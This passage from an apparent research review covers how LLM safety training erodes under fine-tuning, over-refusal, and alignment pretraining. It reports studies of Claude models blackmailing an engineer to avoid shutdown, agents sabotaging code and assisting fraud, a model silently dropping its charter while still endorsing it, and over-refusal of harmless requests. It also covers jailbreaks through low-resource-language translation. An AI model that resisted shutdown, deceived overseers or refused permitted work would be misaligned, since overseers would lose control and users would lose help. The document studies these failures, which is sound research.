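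|D₁| ΔL₁ + |D₂| ΔL₂ ≈ 0, which gives ΔL₂ ≈ −k ΔL₁.

The proof drops a term as large as the result, so the result is missing a minus sign. The system is therefore more like a lever with one long arm than a spring, the wrong analogy here. A tiny movement at the pretraining end produces a large movement in the opposite direction at the safety end.

The new data, D₃, determine whether the model's fit to the safety data gets better or worse. The fit gets worse if D₃ resembles pretraining text more than refusals. But the proof assumes that the three datasets are unrelated, in which case the fit improves slightly. This is because unrelated data flatten an average that pretraining text dominates, which leaves more probability for everything else.

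Ji and colleagues say the main weakness of their theory is its assumption that path probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few paths are very common and most are rare. This matters less than they suggest, because the balance between gains and losses holds for any distribution.

A more serious problem is that the theory describes a model that trains on all its data at once. Suppose the pretraining data contain a million replies to harmful requests, 1% of them refusals, and the safety data contain 1,000 more, all refusals. A model that matched the weighted average would refuse 1.1% of the time, so safety training would barely have worked. Adding 100 replies that comply lengthens the code for a refusal by 0.00014 bits and shortens the average code for the pretraining replies by a thousandth of that. This is the predicted ratio, but the effect is tiny.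 Real safety training works because it comes after pretraining, when the model no longer trains on the data that would outweigh it. Those data are also absent during later fine-tuning, so they can help return the model to its earlier behaviour only through what they have left in its weights.

The theory also treats a lossy model as a lossless code, which stores every dataset to the same depth and never drops one to make room for another. But in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, a model could store almost nothing of one part of its data while learning the rest well. The tree also contains replies without the requests that prompted them, so it can't represent a rule that applies only after a harmful request. Such a rule can be strong even if refusals are rare overall.

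### Two tests of elasticity

The theory's problems don't rule out the effect, which Ji and colleagues also tested for directly. In the first test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saving a copy of the model after each third of the data. They collected each copy's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers and vice versa. If models resist fine-tuning, returning to an earlier state should be easier than moving to a later one, so training later copies on earlier copies' answers should give a lower training loss.

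Going back gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The largest gap was 0.2268 against 0.3229, but in six comparisons the difference was less than 2%, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721. Four of those six were among the nine comparisons on safety data. The two directions also used different answers as targets. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, any model would have a lower loss on them. A fair test would also measure how well an unrelated model learned each set of answers.

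The second test was for rebound. The researchers first trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They also ran the test with positive and negative film reviews. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B behaved more safely after training on more safe answers. But the models given the largest number of safe answers also declined fastest during the unsafe training, and they ended up less safe than the others. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Among Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, it was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in copies of TinyLlama saved later in pretraining.

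The most interesting result is that models that started with higher scores finished with lower ones. Having further to fall could explain a faster decline, but not a lower final score. Even so, the test can't establish that the models were returning to their pretraining behaviour, because the unsafe examples pushed them in the same direction. Their scores could have levelled off because they had reached that behaviour, or only because they had learned the new examples. The researchers found the same pattern when they reversed the order for film reviews, teaching negative ones first, but ordinary relearning might well produce it in both directions too.

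Differences between the two datasets could also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* found that an apparently rapid recovery in misaligned models can depend mostly on the length of the replies. The safety tests used models of at most 13 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. The researchers tested a 72-billion-parameter model only on film reviews.

### Other reasons why refusals disappear

If refusal depends mainly on the first few words of a reply, fine-tuning can remove it without changing what the model knows about harm. Suppose a model opens with a refusal after 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Fine-tuning it on mathematics problems, where every reply starts with an answer, might make the odds of answering 20 times higher for all requests. Refusals of harmless requests would fall unnoticeably, from 0.1% to 0.005%, but refusals of harmful ones would fall from 95% to 49%.

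This change lowers the loss on each harmless example by only 0.0014 bits, but no example in the data counteracts it. The change would raise the loss on a single refusal by almost 1 bit, enough to offset the reduction from about 700 harmless examples. By this arithmetic, mixing a few refusals into the new data should prevent much of the damage, for the same reason that a few hundred were enough to teach the behaviour.

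Ordinary forgetting is a broader explanation than elasticity. Fine-tuning can weaken anything the new data don't rehearse, and safety training is just one of the more recent things a model has learned. Elasticity is the more specific claim that the model moves towards its pretraining behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on newer models in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen from a set of 15,000 either at random or by how much each one would change the weights.

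| Model | Before | Examples calling for moderate changes | Random examples | Examples calling for the largest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

The figures are rates of compliance with harmful requests. The most damaging examples also left the models closest to their pretrained versions. In Llama, the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.51 after the most damaging examples and 0.68 after the moderate ones. In Qwen, it was 0.14 and 0.18. Elasticity predicts this, but Bach and colleagues also found that the damaging examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, unlike the long replies these models normally give. Learning to answer briefly could bring a model closer to its pretrained version, because ordinary text is less wordy than a chatbot's replies. It would also change how the model's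 replies begin.

For more direct evidence, they checked whether the damaging examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values. The correlation was modest in the last layer (0.18 to 0.41, depending on the model and the type of weight) and absent in the middle layers. If refusal depends mostly on layers 8 to 11, as Zong and colleagues found in similar models, fine-tuning probably isn't reversing the original safety training there. It may be changing how later layers turn a decision to refuse into words. These results support elasticity as a rough description of where fine-tuned models end up, but don't establish it as the cause.

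Dataset size also can't explain why some rare behaviours last much longer than others. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch to German after a trigger phrase, and the behaviour faded only slowly even though it came from a small share of the data. The important difference is probably context. Later training text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, whereas almost every example in an instruction dataset contains a request followed by an answer, which competes directly with refusals.

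### Does earlier safety training last longer?

If refusals are fragile because models see few examples of them, and only late in training, adding safety data to pretraining should help. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harm and had another model rewrite the harmful ones with explanations and context, which produced about 100 billion tokens. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then rewrote those as articles on ethics. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text.

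Maini and colleagues gave a standard model and several safety-pretrained models the same safety fine-tuning, after which all of them rarely complied with harmful requests. They then trained the models on school mathematics. Compliance with harmful requests nearly quadrupled in the standard model, to 38.8%, but barely rose in the safety-pretrained ones. They repeated the experiment with different pretraining data to find out which changes mattered.

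| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |

Adding the warning tags lowered the rate to about 8%. The tags work with a text generation method that discards possible continuations if the model gives a warning tag a high probability of coming next. With tags introduced only during fine-tuning, the rate after mathematics training was about 30%.

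Removing harmful text made the model less safe, perhaps because it had seen less of the content it was supposed to refuse. A model can also work out harmful information from harmless facts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. They removed every statement of how to cause a given harm, but kept statements about each drug's side effects. After safety training and then harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43% of harmful questions, because it had learned to reverse the side-effect statements. Removing those statements as well brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

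The safety-pretrained models saw safety data earlier and saw far more of it, so these experiments can't separate timing from quantity. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the safety data was introduced in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* Their models trained on 600 billion tokens and received the safety data from the beginning, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Before receiving any safety data, the models saw only text that had passed a safety filter.

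Starting safety training at the beginning of pretraining gave the model the most safety data, but didn't always produce the most durable refusals. With ordinary text generation, the models that started after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest before any fine-tuning, and the 20% model did best after mathematics training. Starting at the beginning was better only with the generation method that relies on warning tags. Starting at the beginning also produced the clearest separation between safe and harmful text in the models' activations, so a model can distinguish harmful text more clearly without refusing harmful requests more reliably.

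These results count against a simple rule that more safety data makes refusals last longer. But the error bars on the compliance rates appear to cover repeated sampling from each model, not repeated pretraining, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the pattern. Every schedule with safety data also continued it to the end of pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that the effects of early safety training would last if that training stopped early. In *Hubble*, passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no trace in the basic memorization tests.

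Li and colleagues split pretraining text into segments of roughly 100 words and added a short label after each one, marking it as safe or unsafe and giving the kind of harm if it was unsafe. They ended the text after an unsafe label. A model trained this way keeps checking what it has just written and can stop partway through a harmful reply, so its safety depends less on the first few words.

One model learned to write verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, and another learned to write them only in post-training. The first recognised 91% of unsafe replies and the second 80%. Both remained safe after harmless fine-tuning. In this case, earlier training did make a safety behaviour last longer when the fine-tuning data were harmful, as the first model mostly continued to write verdicts while the second soon stopped.

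However, Li and colleagues helped both models by mixing about 30 examples from the original post-training into each new dataset and starting every reply with the marker that opens a verdict. With these two measures, the model trained on verdicts from the start complied with none of the harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. The released model from Maini and colleagues complied with more than 75% of the requests after harmful fine-tuning, even with the 30 examples. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can require such measures, but one that publishes its model's weights can't.

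## Does safety training cover rare cases it did not include?

No developer can include every request in a model's safety training, so the model has to apply what it has learned to requests it has never seen. This is especially hard for edge cases, which are requests whose right answer differs from that of the common requests they resemble. "How do I kill a Python process?" sounds violent but is only about stopping a computer program. Other requests are more serious than they sound. Someone might ask which painkiller to buy because everyone in the flat has had a headache since the heating came on. Usually the right answer would be the name of a painkiller, but here the cause may be carbon monoxide, so the model should tell everyone to leave at once.

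Refusing the Python question is a false refusal, and a general tendency to refuse harmless questions is called over-refusal. Benchmarks for over-refusal use questions like this one. XSTest, for example, has 250 that sound alarming but are harmless. A model can answer all of them and still fail to notice the danger of carbon monoxide in the other example.

### A short rule and its exceptions

One explanation of over-refusal is that a simple rule can compress the fine-tuning data almost as well as a more accurate one. Suppose a dataset contains 20,000 ordinary requests, all answered, and 1,000 that use violent words. The assistant refuses 990 of the 1,000 and answers the other ten, which are harmless. A model that gives every request the same small chance of refusal needs about 5,760 bits to encode which ones the assistant refused. With the rule "refuse when violent words appear", it needs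 only about 80. Recognising the ten exceptions can save at most those 80 bits, and it requires a more complicated rule that depends on what the user wants. If the dataset contains no harmless requests with violent words, the more complicated rule saves no bits over the simple one.

A model may over-refuse because it has kept a short rule for refusing and dropped the exceptions. This interpretation is not established, but fine-tuning experiments can test it. If it is right, harmless wording that often accompanies harmful requests should start to trigger refusals. Harmless training examples should also reduce over-refusal most when they share that wording, because those are the only harmless examples the short rule gets wrong.

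*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) proposes a related mechanism in models trained to reason. The model first learns simple cues, such as a request's format or the word "exploit". Once those cues predict the refusals, little loss remains to train it to recognise harmful intent.

### Harmless wording that triggers refusals

Experiments in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) bear on both predictions. Xue, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove only the harm. For example, a request for how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for how to get documents from the cabinet legally and securely. A version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything declined 4% of the rewritten requests. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers, it declined 71% of them, and 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped details such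 as the cabinet. Refusals therefore became less common as the wording moved away from the training data.

They then compared two sets of harmless examples to use alongside the refusals. One had about 22,000 general requests, and the other had 248 examples made from the rewritten requests. The table shows how often the Llama model refused harmless requests.

| Harmless requests | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
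|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| General questions | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Alarming-sounding questions (OR-Bench) | 17% | 100% | 59% |

The matched examples did far better, as the compression account predicts, but the comparison probably overstates their advantage. The model trained with the general examples refused nearly all mathematics problems, which is strange after training on 22,000 ordinary answers. A similar mixture hardly changed general benchmark scores in experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, so the general examples may have had an unusually weak effect in this set-up. Even with the matched examples, the model refused many more harmless requests than before safety training. It also complied with about 4% of harmful requests, compared with less than 1% for the model trained with the general examples.

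Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, looked at why refusals spread from harmful requests to similar harmless ones. A training step on one request, *x*, changes the probability of refusing another, *x′*, roughly in proportion to the size of

K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ.

Here *z* is the list of scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next token, and ∇*z* describes how those scores respond to small changes in the weights. K is large when the same weights affect the answers to both requests. Lu and colleagues estimated K for the first token of a reply, using 25 requests of each kind. K was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, and it stayed high throughout safety training. Learning to refuse a harmful request therefore made the model more likely to refuse these harmless ones too.

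Their remedy is to separate the two kinds of request before safety training starts. They used contrastive learning on 250 harmless questions from XSTest and 500 harmful requests, training the lower half of the network to represent the two groups differently. They then ran ordinary safety training with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals. On OR-Bench, compliance rose from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 59% to 85% for Llama 3 8B. The share of safe replies to harmful requests fell by only one or two percentage points. However, Llama lost some general ability, with its score on a set of hard science questions falling from 56% to 51%.

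Adding the 250 harmless questions to ordinary safety training worked less well. Compliance rose to 53% for Qwen and did not rise for Llama. The 248 matched examples may have succeeded because Xue and colleagues made them from the harmful training requests and used no other harmless data. The XSTest questions were not made from those requests and were about 1% of the mixture. Exceptions may change the rule only if they are close to the harmful examples and carry enough weight in the loss.

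Researchers can also produce exceptions in bulk. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, generated 16,000 harmless requests on 44 sensitive topics. One language model wrote each request to sound dangerous, and a second judged whether it was. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model in a pool refused it and a final check found it harmless. They turned about 15,000 of the requests into training examples by adding answers that distinguish the safe reading of a request from the unsafe one. They report that fine-tuning on these examples greatly reduced unnecessary refusals without making models less safe.

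They also tested 29 models on 1,100 requests that human annotators had checked. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with fewer than half, and DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88%. These figures overstate how often the models refuse in ordinary use, because the procedure selected requests that models tend to refuse. Developers have also since replaced these models.

### Reasons or verdicts?

Most safety examples pair a harmful request with a refusal that gives no reason, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". If a model learned why the request was harmful, it might do better on requests it hasn't seen.

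Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, fine-tuned 15 base models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on 1,800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. One version of the data paired the harmful requests with plain refusals, and another added an explanation of the problem, written by GPT-4, before each refusal. Llama 2 70B answered 64% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on plain refusals and 96% after training on explanations, with no increase in compliance with harmful requests. Explanations written by the models themselves helped less, and in Gemma 2 9B they raised compliance on one set of harmful requests from 7% to 10%.

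Finished chat models also improved when the prompt told them to reason before answering. Llama 2 7B answered 94% of the harmless questions with this prompt, up from 84%. These models could evidently tell harmless questions from harmful ones, but did not do so by default.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the safety replies. The table shows how often two of the models complied with XSTest's harmless questions and with a set of malicious instructions.

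| Form of the safety replies | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless | Llama 3.1 8B: malicious | Mistral 7B: harmless | Mistral 7B: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Kim and Kim report the same trend with larger safety datasets. The order of the reasons and the refusal also mattered. When the reasons came first, both models in the table complied with 60% of the harmless questions, more than after training on refusals alone. Putting the reasons after the refusal, when the model has already decided, made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions than a refusal alone did. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar order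 inside the network: a shared signal to refuse comes first, and later layers add the reason.

The fixed opening may matter more than the act of refusing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the reasons, Llama's compliance with harmless questions fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Using 15 different refusals instead of one raised compliance from 39% to 55%. These results fit the compression account well. A model can predict an opening shared by every safety reply as soon as it detects something alarming in the request, but it has to identify what the user is asking before it can predict even the first word of a reply that starts with "Counterfeiting money is illegal".

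In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal only to training replies about one keyword, such as "steal", which affected about 51 of the 256 examples. Compliance with harmless questions containing "steal" fell from 64% to 52%, but it didn't fall when the refusals were paired with a different keyword. The results for "drug", "kill" and "shoot" were broadly similar. The result for "money" is less convincing because compliance on those questions dropped from 60% to 36% when the refusals were paired with "money", but also dropped to 42% when they were paired with any of the other words.

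Leaving out the refusal raised compliance with malicious instructions from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral. On four benchmarks of disguised harmful requests, however, models trained on reasons alone did as well as those trained on refusals with reasons. A developer might accept a few more harmful answers about petty crime in exchange for many fewer false refusals, but would be unlikely to accept more harmful answers about biological weapons.

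Training on reasons also improved how models behave as agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied scenarios that tempt Anthropic's Claude models to do wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

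The researchers matched that last result using 3 million tokens of conversations, compared with 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios. These conversations looked nothing like the test. The user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. Training on scenarios close to the test also carried over poorly to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

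These experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons as cleanly as those by Kim and Kim. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles it wants Claude to follow. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, although the unrewritten answers presumably gave reasons too. The quality of the reasons seems to matter at least as much as their presence.

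### Principles and stories about AI

A model also learns how AI systems are supposed to behave from ordinary text, including science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model itself behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic documents, amounting to about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. These documents included news stories, research papers and film plots. Each test question offered an AI assistant one acceptable action and one harmful one.

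| Training data | Harmful choices on topics in the documents | Harmful choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI worked equally well on the 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents. After post-training, the model trained on them still did better than the model trained on ordinary text. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

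But all the questions had the same two-choice form, so they were less varied than real use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) applied the method to a model about the size of o4-mini, using 230,000 of the same documents. The model then had reasoning training on mathematics and code, but no safety training. The documents still had the expected effect on the two-choice questions, though a smaller one. In more realistic conversations, models trained on stories of good AI and models trained on stories of bad AI mostly had similar scores, which were at least as high as those of a model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, the documents made no overall difference.

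OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making alignment more prominent to the model, whatever the AI in the story does. Tice and colleagues report a result consistent with this: after post-training, their model trained on text about misbehaving AI made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Rewarding good conduct directly may carry over more reliably than training on documents, since Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the traits they rewarded persisted in new subject areas and under adversarial pressure.

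Anthropic had more success with documents specifically about Claude. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories of AI behaving admirably, none of them aimed at the blackmail test. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Unlike in OpenAI's experiment, the training that followed the documents encouraged the same behaviour as they did.

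Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested whether models follow a charter in cases their later training did not cover. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews, and trained models on documents about clerks who follow a charter with rules on fairness and qualifications. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. In tests where the charter favoured a more expensive crew, a 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the training assignments, or 2%, with ones that chose the cheapest crew against the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

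Just 164 examples could have such a large effect because the other 98% fitted both motives equally well. "Choose the cheapest" is also a much shorter rule than the charter. In the reverse experiment, the model had read about profit-seeking clerks, and 2% of the assignments favoured the charter. It still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, perhaps because the shorter rule is easier to keep.

The model that had switched to the cheapest crews could still recall the charter when asked, and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, but no longer followed it by default. A developer who only asked the model about its principles would not have noticed the change.

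Baines and colleagues also tested coverage of rare cases directly, by demonstrating five of the charter's seven rules in fine-tuning and including the other two only in the documents. The 110-billion-parameter model followed the undemonstrated rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without worked examples. In a second test, with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of the rules made models less likely to follow the others. Most of these results come from single training runs, and Anthropic's documents may simply be better. Still, the results suggest that describing a principle works much less well than showing examples of it.

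### Requests in languages with little training data

A request may also be rare only because of its language. The usual rules apply to a request in Hausa for help with a crime, and most models would refuse the same request in English. Safety training in English covers the Hausa request only if the model recognises the harm in Hausa too.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of languages with little training data. In one, from 2023, GPT-4 complied with 79% of harmful requests when they were translated into such languages, but with less than 15% in widely used ones. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites a finding that training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of data but only 20% in those with little. These figures come from models of 2023 and 2024, so they are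 a poor guide to current rates.

As the previous section described, adding a single direction to a model's activations can make it refuse. Earlier work found that a direction taken from one language controls refusals in others almost perfectly, but Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. Directions from languages in which the model's safety training worked at least partly transferred widely to other languages. Directions from languages in which it worked badly did not reliably control refusals in any language. The model probably has one refusal rule that many languages share, but in the languages where safety training works badly, its activations don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones clearly enough to trigger that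 rule.

Some remedies therefore try to bring those languages closer to the ones the model handles well. Lemofouet and colleagues describe methods that adjust a small share of the weights so that harmful requests in a low-resource language produce activations more like those produced by the same requests in English. Another study found that translating text into English before checking it for toxicity usually worked better than using a multilingual classifier.

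Translating English safety data doesn't add information that the data lacked. In one study, the open model GPT-OSS-20B's responses to Hausa speakers described toxic local products as safe for people. A model could apply the safety rules it learned in English perfectly and still make this mistake, because avoiding it requires information about the products. Safety examples written by people who live where the language is spoken would help more than translated ones.

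### Estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests

A developer who can't train on every edge case may at least want to know how often the model will fail. Ordinary testing can't establish very low rates. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would have 30,000 failures daily.

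*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gets more information from each test query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. Suppose one query out of 10,000 leads to a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the others never do. Trying each query once will almost certainly find nothing. Measuring the elicitation probabilities would reveal an average rate of one in 10 million, or ten failures a day for a service that handles 100 million queries a day.

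The method then extrapolates to untested queries. Larger samples tend to contain a more dangerous worst query. If the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000 and one in 10,000 among 10,000, the trend points to one in ten among 10 million. The paper fits such trends with extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

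The forecast assumes that future queries will resemble past ones and that the tested queries already reveal the shape of the tail. The paper suggests drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast once the model is in service. Developers can also search deliberately for queries that cause failures, but a search can find failures too unlikely to occur in practice and miss others that would. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth testing. A sample chosen this way contains a higher share of failures than ordinary traffic, so a developer would have to correct for the selection before estimating how often failures occur.

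The Good-Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much a sample leaves out. If 5% of the requests in a sample are each the only one of their kind, about 5% of new requests will be of a kind the sample doesn't contain. The estimate can't identify those kinds or show how the model would respond to them.

Forecasting also requires someone to specify the behaviour in advance. A year after the first reports of blackmail by AI agents, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Even an accurate forecast of the blackmail rate would not have predicted any of them.

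## What happens to rare content when a model is shrunk or copied?

Developers often compress a model again after training it. Pruning removes some of its weights or whole layers, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. Kaya (2026) writes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models people run on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, in which each weight takes one of sixteen values. Developers also copy models indirectly, by training new ones on text generated by existing ones.

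Training leaves out rare content because storing it lowers the loss too little. Most pruning and quantization methods choose which weights to remove, or how to round them, based on the size of the weights or their effect on a small sample of text. This damages whatever those weights helped to store, without directly considering how much that content lowers the loss, so rare content may not be lost first.

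### Rare and atypical images

The early evidence came from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But accuracy on 637 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average, and relative to that average, the losses were larger than the gains. Rounding the weights to 8 bits had a small effect. The same kind of test flagged 119 to 144 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

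They also selected the images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed, and asked 85 people to describe a sample. About 44% of these images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. About 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. Pruning therefore seems to change answers mostly on atypical or ambiguous photographs. This is partly because of how the images were selected, since any two groups of networks are most likely to disagree about images that neither classifies reliably. Converting weights to 16 bits, which hardly affects a network, produced about 2,000 disagreements, roughly as many as removing 30% to 50% of the weights.

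*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) examined networks trained to classify whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the networks wrongly labelled people blond rose by half for men and by 6% for women. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression preserves average accuracy by giving up accuracy on uncommon attributes.

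How well the networks recognise people who really are blond is a more direct test, because the men wrongly called blond are not the rare group. The result depends on how one measures the loss.

| | Blond men | Blond women |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised before pruning | 37.4% | 80.9% |
| Recognised after pruning | 32.1% | 73.2% |
| Loss in percentage points | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Share of original accuracy kept | 86% | 90% |

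The networks lost more percentage points on blond women but kept a smaller share of their original accuracy on blond men.

A larger study of medical images also found that pruning harms rare classes more. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned networks that read chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In the X-ray collection, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. With all four pruning methods, rarer classes generally lost a fifth of their original score at lighter levels of pruning than common classes did, and lost more by the end. Khalid and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that networks learn many overlapping features for common diseases and few for rare ones, so removing weights is more likely to destroy something essential to a rare class.

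Their measure, average precision, also exaggerates the pattern somewhat. Random guessing scores about the same as a class's share of the test images, which is 38% for the most common X-ray label and 0.3% for the rarest, so the common label's score has much less room to fall.

### Common facts can lose more

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found nearly the opposite in language models. They applied 11 pruning and quantization methods, most of them at several strengths, to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They split PopQA's questions into equal thirds by how popular their subjects were. The compressed models still generally answered questions about popular subjects best, but in 104 of 105 comparisons they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on the least popular third than on the most popular third.

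The gap was small for standard 4-bit quantization, where every group stayed within about 5 percentage points of the overall share. It was much larger for a type of pruning that removes a fixed proportion of the weights from each small block. On a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail, obscure facts kept the larger share in 82 of 105 comparisons, though the gap was usually smaller.

After pruning, a model can remain more accurate on popular subjects than on obscure ones even though it has lost a larger share of its correct answers about the popular ones. As an invented example, suppose a model correctly answers 500 of 1,000 questions about popular subjects and 100 of 1,000 about obscure ones. After pruning, it correctly answers 300 and 80. It is still more accurate on popular subjects, at 30% against 8%, but it has lost 40% of its correct answers about them and only 20% of those about obscure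 subjects.

One possible reason is that the few obscure facts a model can recall are unusually well stored, perhaps because they appeared in the training data much more often than their subjects' page views suggest. But this explanation works only if most obscure facts are either firmly stored or absent. If strength of storage followed a bell curve, most of the obscure facts a model can recall would be only just strong enough, and pruning would remove them first. Gu and colleagues observed all-or-nothing storage, which makes the explanation more plausible.

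The model may also have guessed many of its correct answers about obscure subjects. For example, it can often infer someone's country from their name without having stored anything about them. The next table splits the invented numbers, assuming that the model can guess 60 answers correctly in each group and that pruning leaves this ability intact.

| | Popular subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
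| Correct before pruning | 500 (60 guessed, 440 stored) | 100 (60 guessed, 40 stored) |
| Correct after pruning | 300 (60 guessed, 240 stored) | 80 (60 guessed, 20 stored) |
| Share of all correct answers kept | 60% | 80% |
| Share of stored facts kept | 55% | 50% |

In this case, pruning destroys a larger share of the stored facts about obscure subjects, even though overall accuracy on questions about them falls less. Wu and colleagues did not separate stored answers from guesses. A fairer test would exclude questions with guessable answers and compare popular and obscure facts that the original model recalled with equal confidence.

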